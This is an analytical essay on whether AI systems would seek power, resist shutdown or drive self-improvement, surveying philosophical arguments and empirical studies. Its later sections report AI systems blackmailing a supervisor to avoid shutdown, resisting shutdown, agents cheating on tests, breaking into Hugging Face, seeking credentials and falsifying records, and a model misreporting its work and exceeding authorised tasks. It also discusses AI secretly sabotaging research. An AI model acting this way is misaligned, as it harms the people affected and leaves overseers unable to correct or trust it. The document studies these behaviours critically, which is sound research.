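In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Only the second claim predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

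Russell's coffee robot had a reason to press the button however unlikely a shutdown was, because pressing it had no drawback. If pressing it instead delayed the coffee enough to lose 1% of the coffee's value, the robot should press it only if the chance of being switched off was above 1%. On a short errand, that chance may well be lower. But if the chance of a shutdown is 0.1% a day, a machine working on a 1,000-day project has a 63% chance of being interrupted. Long projects therefore give a machine much more reason to protect itself.

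Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. If Sia makes a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. The 3/4 in the small case is higher only because staying on lets the agent choose among A, B and C later. If chance picked among them instead, the agent would have to compare the value of O with the average value of the other three. With symmetric random values, each would be higher half the time.

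Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave more choices open, but he stresses that these aren't always the options that protect Sia's life or give her power in the ordinary sense. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards leaving less to chance. An option with one certain outcome can be as good as the best possible outcome, while one that spreads the chances over many outcomes averages good and bad ones, so it is seldom the best option. This last bias can be small. In an example with three options, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias could even work against survival, since a very disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its life than by continuing it.

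He also questions the way many such models let different actions lead to exactly the same outcome. In reality, a machine could care how an outcome comes about. It might prefer to be switched off after finishing its work rather than halfway through. The 3/4 in the small case depends partly on treating every shutdown as the same. If there were three different ways of being switched off, and the machine could choose among those too, staying on would be best only half the time.

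Supporters of the argument could reply that seeking power would have very little downside for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that this assumes something about the machine's desires, because a downside is whatever the machine doesn't want. He is partly right, but a more capable machine could usually gain the same resources in less time, and time matters for many goals.

The bigger problem with Gallow's model is that it assumes a machine's goals are chosen at random, which nobody will do. He grants the assumption for the sake of argument and notes that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Training could make power-seeking rarer, because people will try to train it away. But it could also make power-seeking more common, because companies want AI to run businesses and finish long projects, and money and computing power are useful for both. We can't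 determine which effect is larger from Gallow's results or from the theorem of Turner and colleagues.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin finds a gap at an earlier step in the argument. The claim that resources promote almost any goal requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. He considers two leading accounts, one based on probability, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of convergence.

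Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, criticised the leading theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concludes that the argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. A weak version, that power is often useful, is easy to accept. But predicting that people will lose control requires showing that machines would pursue enough power to take control from them.

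### Machines that don't maximise

The argument also assumes that a machine with a goal will take any good opportunity to advance it. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that this is true of a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves one consistent measure of value. No real system can maximise perfectly, because the calculations are intractable. She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without maximising anything, and places them on a rough spectrum.

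Systems with the same goal can range widely in what they do to achieve it. At one end is a simple thermostat. A better one might also control the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. This last system is a threat to people and the simple thermostat isn't, although both aim to keep a room at a certain temperature.

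Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to do so. Likewise, an AI that manages Walmart might behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan and negotiate, but it wouldn't build technology to control customers' brains, because human managers don't do that.

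A system with inconsistent preferences can waste resources by working against itself. This gives it a reason to become more consistent, which might turn a weak pseudo-agent into a maximiser. Grace accepts that this pressure may exist but says nobody has shown how strong it is. A system could also correct itself badly. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

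Customers may not want maximisers either. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If maximisers tend to cause harm, companies have a commercial reason not to build them, though Grace expects companies to go further towards building maximisers than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

Grace wrote this in August 2022, when she guessed that AI systems were closer to collections of reflexes. Companies have since built agents that work on tasks for hours and try another approach when one fails. These agents are further along her spectrum, but that doesn't show they would take every opportunity to advance a goal. A system can also be dangerous well before it becomes a maximiser. Grace says people may not be very far along the spectrum, yet are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

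### How much power is worth taking

Even a machine that does maximise something may not try to take over. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. States seek power, but a state won't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. An AI system might likewise want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction.

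A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a machine can achieve a result worth 1 by cooperating with people. If it tries to take control, it succeeds with probability q and achieves a result worth V, and if it fails it gets nothing. Let H be the value it places on avoiding the harm that the attempt would do. Trying to take control is worth it only if

qV − H > 1

For a coffee robot, V is hardly more than 1, because ruling the world would barely improve its chance of delivering one cup. Even if H were zero, the robot would try to take over only if it were almost certain to succeed. For a machine whose goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, V might be a million, because it could use every computer on Earth. If H were zero, this machine would try even if its chance of success were only slightly above one in a million, but if H were greater than V, it would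 never try.

Smaller steps towards power are easier to justify. A machine might have good reason to reserve some extra computing time long before it had any reason to seize a data centre, because reserving time takes little effort and is unlikely to provoke anyone. Such steps could add up if nobody noticed them.

The value of q depends on the machine's abilities and on how much access and supervision people give it. As machines become more capable, q rises unless safeguards also improve. A machine might therefore cooperate for years because an attempt to take control would fail, then stop cooperating once an attempt was likely to succeed.

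## Whether machines must want to improve themselves

More intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a machine that sought power to achieve its goals might also try to improve itself. But whether or not machines have goals, someone or something has to keep the improvements going. Good skipped this step when he went from saying that an ultraintelligent machine "could" design better machines to saying that there "would" then be an intelligence explosion.

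Chalmers fills the gap with the principle that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. He calls cases where the motive is missing or outweighed by a contrary one "motivational defeaters". These could arise before human-level AI, just after it, or on the way to superintelligence. People might no longer want to continue as the project neared success, or governments might block it with laws, money or military force. Machines more intelligent than people might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they worked out that successors would be against their interests.

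An obvious reply is that a single machine that greatly valued building better ones would be enough to start an explosion. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that machine comes first, but if it comes later, other machines might be able to restrain it. Among companies, as among machines, widespread reluctance wouldn't prevent an explosion unless someone could stop the few that wanted to go ahead.

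### Seed AI and the industrial loop

In one early account of the intelligence explosion, the machine drives its own improvement. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" for a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that once such a system has any intelligence, it can use that intelligence to build more. He admired Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify themselves, and regretted that later researchers had hardly reused the idea.

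Programs that rewrite parts of themselves now exist, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews several of them. Even the most sophisticated, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, need outside tests and criteria designed by people to tell whether a change has helped. Without such feedback, language models that revise their own work tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would need a much fuller description of their own workings to improve without help. That explanation is speculative, but many of the systems they review do depend on outside tests.

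AI companies run a different kind of loop. A company decides to build a better model and sets aside chips for it. AI agents write code and run experiments, people or automatic tests select the changes that work, and the company trains a successor. It sells access to the successor, uses the money to buy more chips, and gives the new model the next round of research tasks. Each system only has to do its assigned task. It doesn't have to want a successor, and it may not even have the information that it is helping to build one.

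The motives in this loop come from people, and they include profit, rivalry and curiosity. Conitzer lists several new companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, including Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks, they agreed that it would not, since a foreign power might then build it first. Conitzer himself asked an AI system to build a language model just to see how far it would get, though he thinks nobody understands the risks of recursive self-improvement.

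In 2010, Chalmers considered building AI that answers questions and carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He doubted that this was feasible, and thought that such systems and any intelligence explosion involving them would be limited. That was reasonable at the time, but today's language models have very broad abilities and do research tasks on request, so it now looks less likely that an AI system needs its own goals to help build the next one.

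### The case for a machine that improves itself

Some AI systems might have goals that reach beyond their current task. Omohundro (2008) argued that such systems would be highly motivated to improve themselves, because a change to a system's software keeps benefiting it for as long as it operates. He accepted that many changes would be bad by the system's own standards, but expected it to look for the good ones.

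The strength of this motive depends on how long the system expects to work. Suppose a machine can spend 10 days making itself 5% more productive. On a 1,000-day project, it would then do 990 × 1.05 ≈ 1,040 days' worth of work, so the improvement is worthwhile. On a 100-day project, it would do only 94.5 days' worth, so it would do better to start work at once. The improvement increases total output only on projects longer than 210 days. A system whose goals end with a short task therefore has little reason to improve itself, but the company that owns it may have a very good reason to improve it, since the company will use the improvement on thousands of tasks.

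Omohundro also thought designers couldn't remove the motive by building in an aversion to self-modification. In a talk posted by Self-Aware Systems, *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a system that feels nauseous when it thinks about changing its source code. It would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the forbidden computations. He called keeping such systems from improving themselves "a really hopeless task". This is too pessimistic as a general claim, because it assumes that the system's other goals always outweigh the aversion. A system that cared most about leaving its code alone would have no reason to look for a workaround.

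### The case for a machine that refuses

The legal scholar Peter Salib reached the opposite conclusion from much the same premises. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in 2023), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the less capable AI that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If high capability doesn't guarantee good goals, and most goals make it useful to gain resources, then an AI system that builds a better one may be creating a dangerous rival.

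Salib considers several ways in which a machine, AI₁, might try to keep its successor, AI₂, on its side. Suppose AI₁ makes paperclips.

- AI₁ could give AI₂ a copy of its own objective. But if the objective rewards each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal, and AI₂ will win.
- AI₁ could have both machines work for a single shared score. But training may have taught AI₁ to value something that merely went along with the score, such as bending metal. AI₂ might learn to value casting metal instead, because casting makes more paperclips. The score would go up, but AI₁ would have lost what it cares about.
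- AI₁ could make exact copies of itself. But if its goal is that AI₁ bends as much metal as possible, and each copy has the same goal for itself, the copies are competitors.

AI₁ also could not simply transfer its actual goals to its successor, because training spreads them across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be about as hard for a machine as aligning machines is for people.

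Whether a machine refuses then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. Salib expects it to recognise the risk first and learn to align its successors last. He reasons that a machine can't deliberately improve itself without some idea of its own goals and of how a better machine might pursue them differently. He also argues that building an aligned successor is only one of many ways to build a capable one. People fit this pattern too, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

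Salib's argument exposes a tension in the usual case for danger. If alignment is very hard and machines reason well about their goals, they should be wary of building successors. But his example of people also counts against his argument, because people who understand the risk keep building more capable AI. Salib attributes this to an arms race and thinks AI systems could avoid one. They might reveal their code to each other, predict each other because they are copies, or have few others to coordinate with.

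He also leaves out the industrial loop. In a footnote, he says that people might use narrow AI systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger, but his argument is about a different kind of self-improvement. So even if he is right about every machine with goals of its own, people could still improve AI using machines that have none.

### Checking the successor, and having a choice

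Omohundro and Salib are both partly right, and a simple calculation shows when each of them is. Suppose a machine can achieve a result worth 1 as it is. A successor that shared its goals would achieve G, while one that didn't would achieve nothing the machine values. If s is the chance that the successor shares its goals, building it is worthwhile only if

sG > 1

If the machine can check the successor's goals reliably, s is close to 1 and almost any improvement is worth making, as Omohundro expected. If it can't, the decision depends on the size of the gain. A machine that would gain only 5% should refuse unless s is above about 95%, while one that could do its work a thousand times better should accept even if s is only 1%. Salib shows that s could be low, but a low s justifies refusal only if G is also modest.

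Some improvements pose little risk to a machine's goals. Better tools, for example, needn't change what it pursues. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be fairly low-risk, although he thinks a very large increase in speed might change a machine's priorities. A machine that wouldn't risk training a successor could still become considerably more capable in these ways.

The calculation also assumes that no successor exists unless the machine builds it. In a company, another system may do the work if the machine refuses. Suppose G is 3 and the successor would have a 20% chance of sharing the machine's goals if the machine helped, but only 5% if it didn't. If no one else would build the successor, the machine should refuse, because helping is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 it gets by refusing. If the company will build the successor anyway, refusing is worth only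 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so the machine does better by helping and trying to influence the result.

An AI system might also try to stop the project. Salib suggests that AI systems could protect themselves by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code, and he presents this as a way AI might save people from building superintelligence. Secret sabotage would slow the intelligence explosion, but it would also mean that the system's owners had already lost control of it.

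### What passes from one generation to the next

If the loop continues, the goals of later systems depend partly on the earlier systems. Chalmers hoped people could take advantage of this by building machines that valued scientific progress, since it would be natural for those machines to build successors that valued it too. But each generation would need to know how to give its successor the values it intended, an ability Salib expects to come last.

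Goals could also drift without any machine intending it. Suppose a company uses its current model to grade the next model's answers during training, and the current model grades confident answers slightly higher than accurate ones. The next model will learn to sound confident. If it then becomes the grader, it may favour confidence even more.

Ord raises a worse possibility, that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of going wrong by itself. If people built each system independently, the twentieth would have a 2% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned system corrupts all those after it, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Faster progress makes this more dangerous because more generations can pass before anyone notices. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would give society less opportunity to learn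 from the harm done by moderately capable models.

A misaligned system would face Salib's problem too, since it would have trouble passing on its exact goals. But it might not need to pass them on. Weakening the tests people use to check its successors could be much easier than designing a successor that shares its goals, and just as harmful to people. People can reduce the risk by keeping the tests out of the system's reach, though this gets harder as AI does more of the research.

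Many people who work on AI safety hope to have AI do alignment research. Conitzer favours some help from AI but calls full automation a contradiction in terms. Building the first automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work that people did, so everything afterwards would depend on how well they did it. His point holds if people then leave the process. If they keep checking each generation, they might still correct mistakes, though he doubts they could keep up with a fast loop.

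### Whether people would stop

If people supply the motive, they can withdraw it. Conitzer's essay is useful here mainly for its two simple games, which show how rivalry affects the decision. It is weak evidence about what AI will do, because its only data come from his own small trial and it relies partly on his impressions from one event.

Two companies each choose whether to start a self-improvement loop. Starting one is worth 1 to the company that does it and causes expected damage r to both companies. In the first game, the damage from two loops adds up. Whatever its rival does, a company that starts a loop changes its own result by 1 − r, so it goes ahead if r is below 1. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is above ½. When r is between ½ and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies start loops even though both would be better off if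 neither did.

In the second game, loops are either all disastrous or all harmless, so a second loop adds no damage. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is lighting candles anyway, the other can't save the house by going without them. With r = 1.5, a company that holds back while its rival goes ahead loses 1.5, but joining in reduces the loss to 0.5.

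| Expected damage, r | Damage adds up | A second loop adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both go ahead and gain | Both go ahead and gain |
| ½ to 1 | Both go ahead and lose | Both go ahead and gain |
| Above 1 | Neither goes ahead | Either both go ahead and lose, or neither does |

Both games assume that the companies agree about the danger. If one believes that r is 0.5 and the other believes it is 1.5, the optimistic company will go ahead in either game. In the second game, the pessimistic company will then join in, because the damage will happen anyway. Real companies can do better than this, because they make such decisions repeatedly and can watch each other, and governments can change the payoffs.

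People seem far from agreeing about the danger. At the October 2026 event, which the safety nonprofit FAR.AI organised, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because the participants were imagining very different outcomes.

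Companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that people could still interrupt the loop. But each company was responding to problems with its own systems, and its decisions did not bind its rivals.

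Competition also pushes AI companies to continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. The other two steps need rivals and governments to agree, and later that month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

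Ord lists milder options than a complete halt, such as limits on how much AI may improve each month and mandatory pauses at certain levels of ability. All require someone to measure progress and enforce the rule. Enforcement would be much harder if AI systems had goals that a pause would frustrate, because companies would have to keep those systems from continuing the work on their own, as well as stop assigning it.

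## Evidence of goals in trained AI systems

Whether AI systems have goals that a pause would frustrate depends largely on how companies train them. The theory of power-seeking assumes a rational machine with a given goal, but nobody programs such a goal into today's systems or can read one from a trained network. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what training rewards and how trained systems behave.

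### How training can produce goals

Companies make an AI agent in roughly three stages, and nobody writes in a desire at any of them.

In the first stage of training, a network learns to imitate a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, by predicting the next word. Much of that text is about people trying to get things, and keeping track of what they want helps the network predict what they will say. For example, a salesman's answer to a customer who says no depends on what the salesman wants. The network learns to track the aims of many characters, including the rogue computers of science fiction, and these aims are often incompatible. It can therefore write as if it had a goal without having a stable goal of its own.

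Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior led to high scores. Suppose that when a step fails, a system gives up nine times out of ten and tries another way once. Only trying another way ever leads to a high score. If each round of training multiplies the odds of trying another way by 1.5, ten rounds raise those odds from 1:9 to more than 6:1. The system now usually tries another way when a step fails, so it has become more goal-directed, even though training rewarded only results.

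Training like this treats all obstacles to a good result alike unless the score distinguishes between them. If a system earns the same points for getting past a bug in the code as for getting past a rule against using somebody else's account, it learns to get past both.

Finally, a company connects the model to tools and deploys it as an agent. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. This continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. With tools, the model can act to get around an obstacle instead of only describing how to do so.

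### When a system learns the wrong goal

In *specification gaming*, a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where it could circle endlessly and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

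Impossible tasks make specification gaming especially likely. Honest work on an impossible task always scores zero. Suppose cheating fools the scorer one time in five, and success is worth 1. If getting caught costs nothing, training can only strengthen cheating. If getting caught costs c, cheating still pays on average when

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × c > 0

which is true whenever c is below 0.25. Developers can prevent this with a large enough penalty or by rewarding a system for reporting that it can't do the task, but they first have to notice the problem.

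A system can also learn the wrong goal when the score used to train it is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a system on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. Running to the end and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour either goal over the other.

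The same ambiguity can affect an agent trained on tasks that nobody interrupts. The aims "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone tells you to stop" earn the same score until someone says stop. In 2025, researchers began to test which of the two aims such agents learn.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known test, which comes from Anthropic. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

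*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in such scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of trials, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. An explicit instruction not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

These percentages don't estimate how often an AI agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they put the threat and the secret in the same small set of emails. On the role-play reading, Claude guessed that blackmail came next, as a reader of thrillers would, because it had learned from fiction how such scenes continue.

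When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the supervisor in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the view that Claude was simply acting out a story, since one might then expect more blackmail when it thought the situation was invented. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Claude may also have learned to behave well in tests, which would be worrying for a different reason.

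Anthropic then changed its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the blackmail results, which Anthropic found in an assessment it ran while training the Claude 4 models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote stories in which AI characters in similar predicaments decide against blackmail and explain why it is wrong. It also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test.

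This success supports the idea that blackmail came from patterns the model had learned, since teaching it other patterns removed the behaviour. It also counts against any claim that more intelligent models must protect themselves, because the newer models are more capable. But the new stories resemble the test, so a blackmail rate of zero on the test is weaker evidence about situations unlike it. A rate of zero also can't rule out rare failures. A model that resorted to blackmail in 3% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 trials.

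In a follow-up to the 2025 study, Anthropic looked for misbehaviour in a broader range of simulated workplaces. Some agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. None of this requires a fear of shutdown, so removing the blackmail did not stop agents from acting against their users' intentions in other ways.

AI agents may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes experiments at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers. They also considered whether the models had a general aversion to harming other agents. In either case, it would be harder to use one AI system to supervise another, even if neither valued its own survival.

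### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler test whose scenario had no secrets or villains. They gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, each model received notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

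According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

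Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's test. Based on the model's written reasoning, the paper concludes that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated plainly that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Resistance to shutdown also disappeared when the DeepMind team told three leading models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. This result, which Thorstad reports too, is the most informative because a system that valued its own survival should have resisted harder. The models behaved as one would expect if they cared about finishing the problems and saw shutdown as an interruption.

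Ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour but do not make it harmless. Russell's coffee robot also resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish. The original instructions did not say whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, and several models put the problems first. A safer system would stop when its instructions conflict. Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, because it kept resisting in most trials even after the researchers had addressed the conflict directly.

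Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer too much from the experiment. The task could not cause significant harm, one study of one task is a weak basis for a broad claim, most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models, and clearer instructions removed much of it. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but he doubts the evidence shows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

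He is right that nobody has shown this. Many goals give a system reasons to avoid a catastrophe, and a system that cares a little about people might continue a mathematics quiz yet stop when lives were at stake. But the remedy is also limited, because Palisade's researchers could rewrite their instructions after seeing what went wrong, while someone trying to stop an agent in an emergency may not get a second attempt.

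### Stable preferences

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then tested whether one set of numerical values, with some random variation, could account for the choices. If it could, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A single set of values fitted the choices of larger, more capable models better. Some of the preferences were disturbing, including cases where a model valued its own existence above the wellbeing of certain people.

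Critics doubt that models' answers to questions about values reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that these answers can change with the format of the question. Forcing a model to choose also produces a ranking, whether or not it has a real preference, much as a person made to choose between two unfamiliar brands will name one.

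Even a perfectly consistent ranking would not show that a model pursues what it ranks highly. A person can consistently say they prefer Rome to Paris without ever trying to visit Rome. There would be good evidence of a goal if an agent gave something up, or worked round an obstacle, to get the outcome it says it prefers. On present evidence, consistent answers make models a little more like the agents in the theory of power-seeking, but they are much weaker evidence of goals than such behaviour would be.

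### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed public evidence of what AI agents were pursuing when they did something seriously wrong outside a laboratory test.

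OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally made impossible to do in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

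Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had a way to work out the correct answer to any task. They could have submitted these answers and scored full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

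METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
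| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60% of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone, and they didn't consistently protect themselves. Some deliberately risked failing their tasks, or ended their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so the sacrifice was often small. Still, their behavior is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive.

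The agents pursued an outcome, passing the test, and kept changing their approach when something blocked them. Two-thirds of the sampled agents also sought infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later. This looks like the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, with a test score as the final goal. It matches the prediction much better than the shutdown tests do, because no experimenter had arranged a choice between resources and obedience.

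Unclear instructions explain less here than they did in Palisade's test. Faulty tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, but their instructions said that only the specified weakness counted. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then went ahead anyway. One acknowledged this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical concerns had a small effect. One agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data. A third objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access, and the agent that had asked dropped the plan. So the agents could apply a rule against manipulating people while breaking into a company's computers. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none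 did.

The agents' efforts at concealment were also narrow. At least 7% of the transcripts contain false records of what an agent had done, which all appear to be small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. METR found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and the clearest cases involved misleading descriptions of malicious code. These findings are somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about their abilities, because the same technique could deceive a person who relied on those records.

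It is less clear why the agents helped each other. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from strangers like messages from teammates. They could also have been imitating people. One agent greeted the discovery of the others with "OH MY GOD!", which sounds like a line from a film. The agents did break into Hugging Face, even if they were playing a role.

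METR's conclusions about motives, including the percentages in the table, are much less certain than the basic facts of the attack. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

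About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the report calls "highly-persistent", so the results may not apply to the models people ordinarily use.

### Persistence and permission

The problem doesn't seem to be confined to research models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

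This may be partly because the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which an AI stops before a task is complete, an improvement reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. One would expect this difficulty if training strengthens persistence in general and developers then have to teach the system which obstacles to respect.

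More capable models don't always behave worse. OpenAI reported that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing its own product on its own staff's tasks. But if the comparison is sound, developers can make a system both more capable and better behaved, although GPT-6.1 shows that behaviour can worsen again in the next version.

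### Faulty instructions, role-play or an early warning

All these cases can be explained in more than one way. Critics of the alarming interpretation blame faulty instructions or role-play. Others see an early form of what theorists predicted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for instance, predicts that disaster will come from strange actions that nobody asked for and that training produces in complicated ways, rather than from hatred.

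These accounts could all be true at once. A system could learn persistence from rewards, express it the way a fictional robot would, and act on it mainly when its instructions allow it. It would be useful to know what would happen if people changed one cause and left the others alone.

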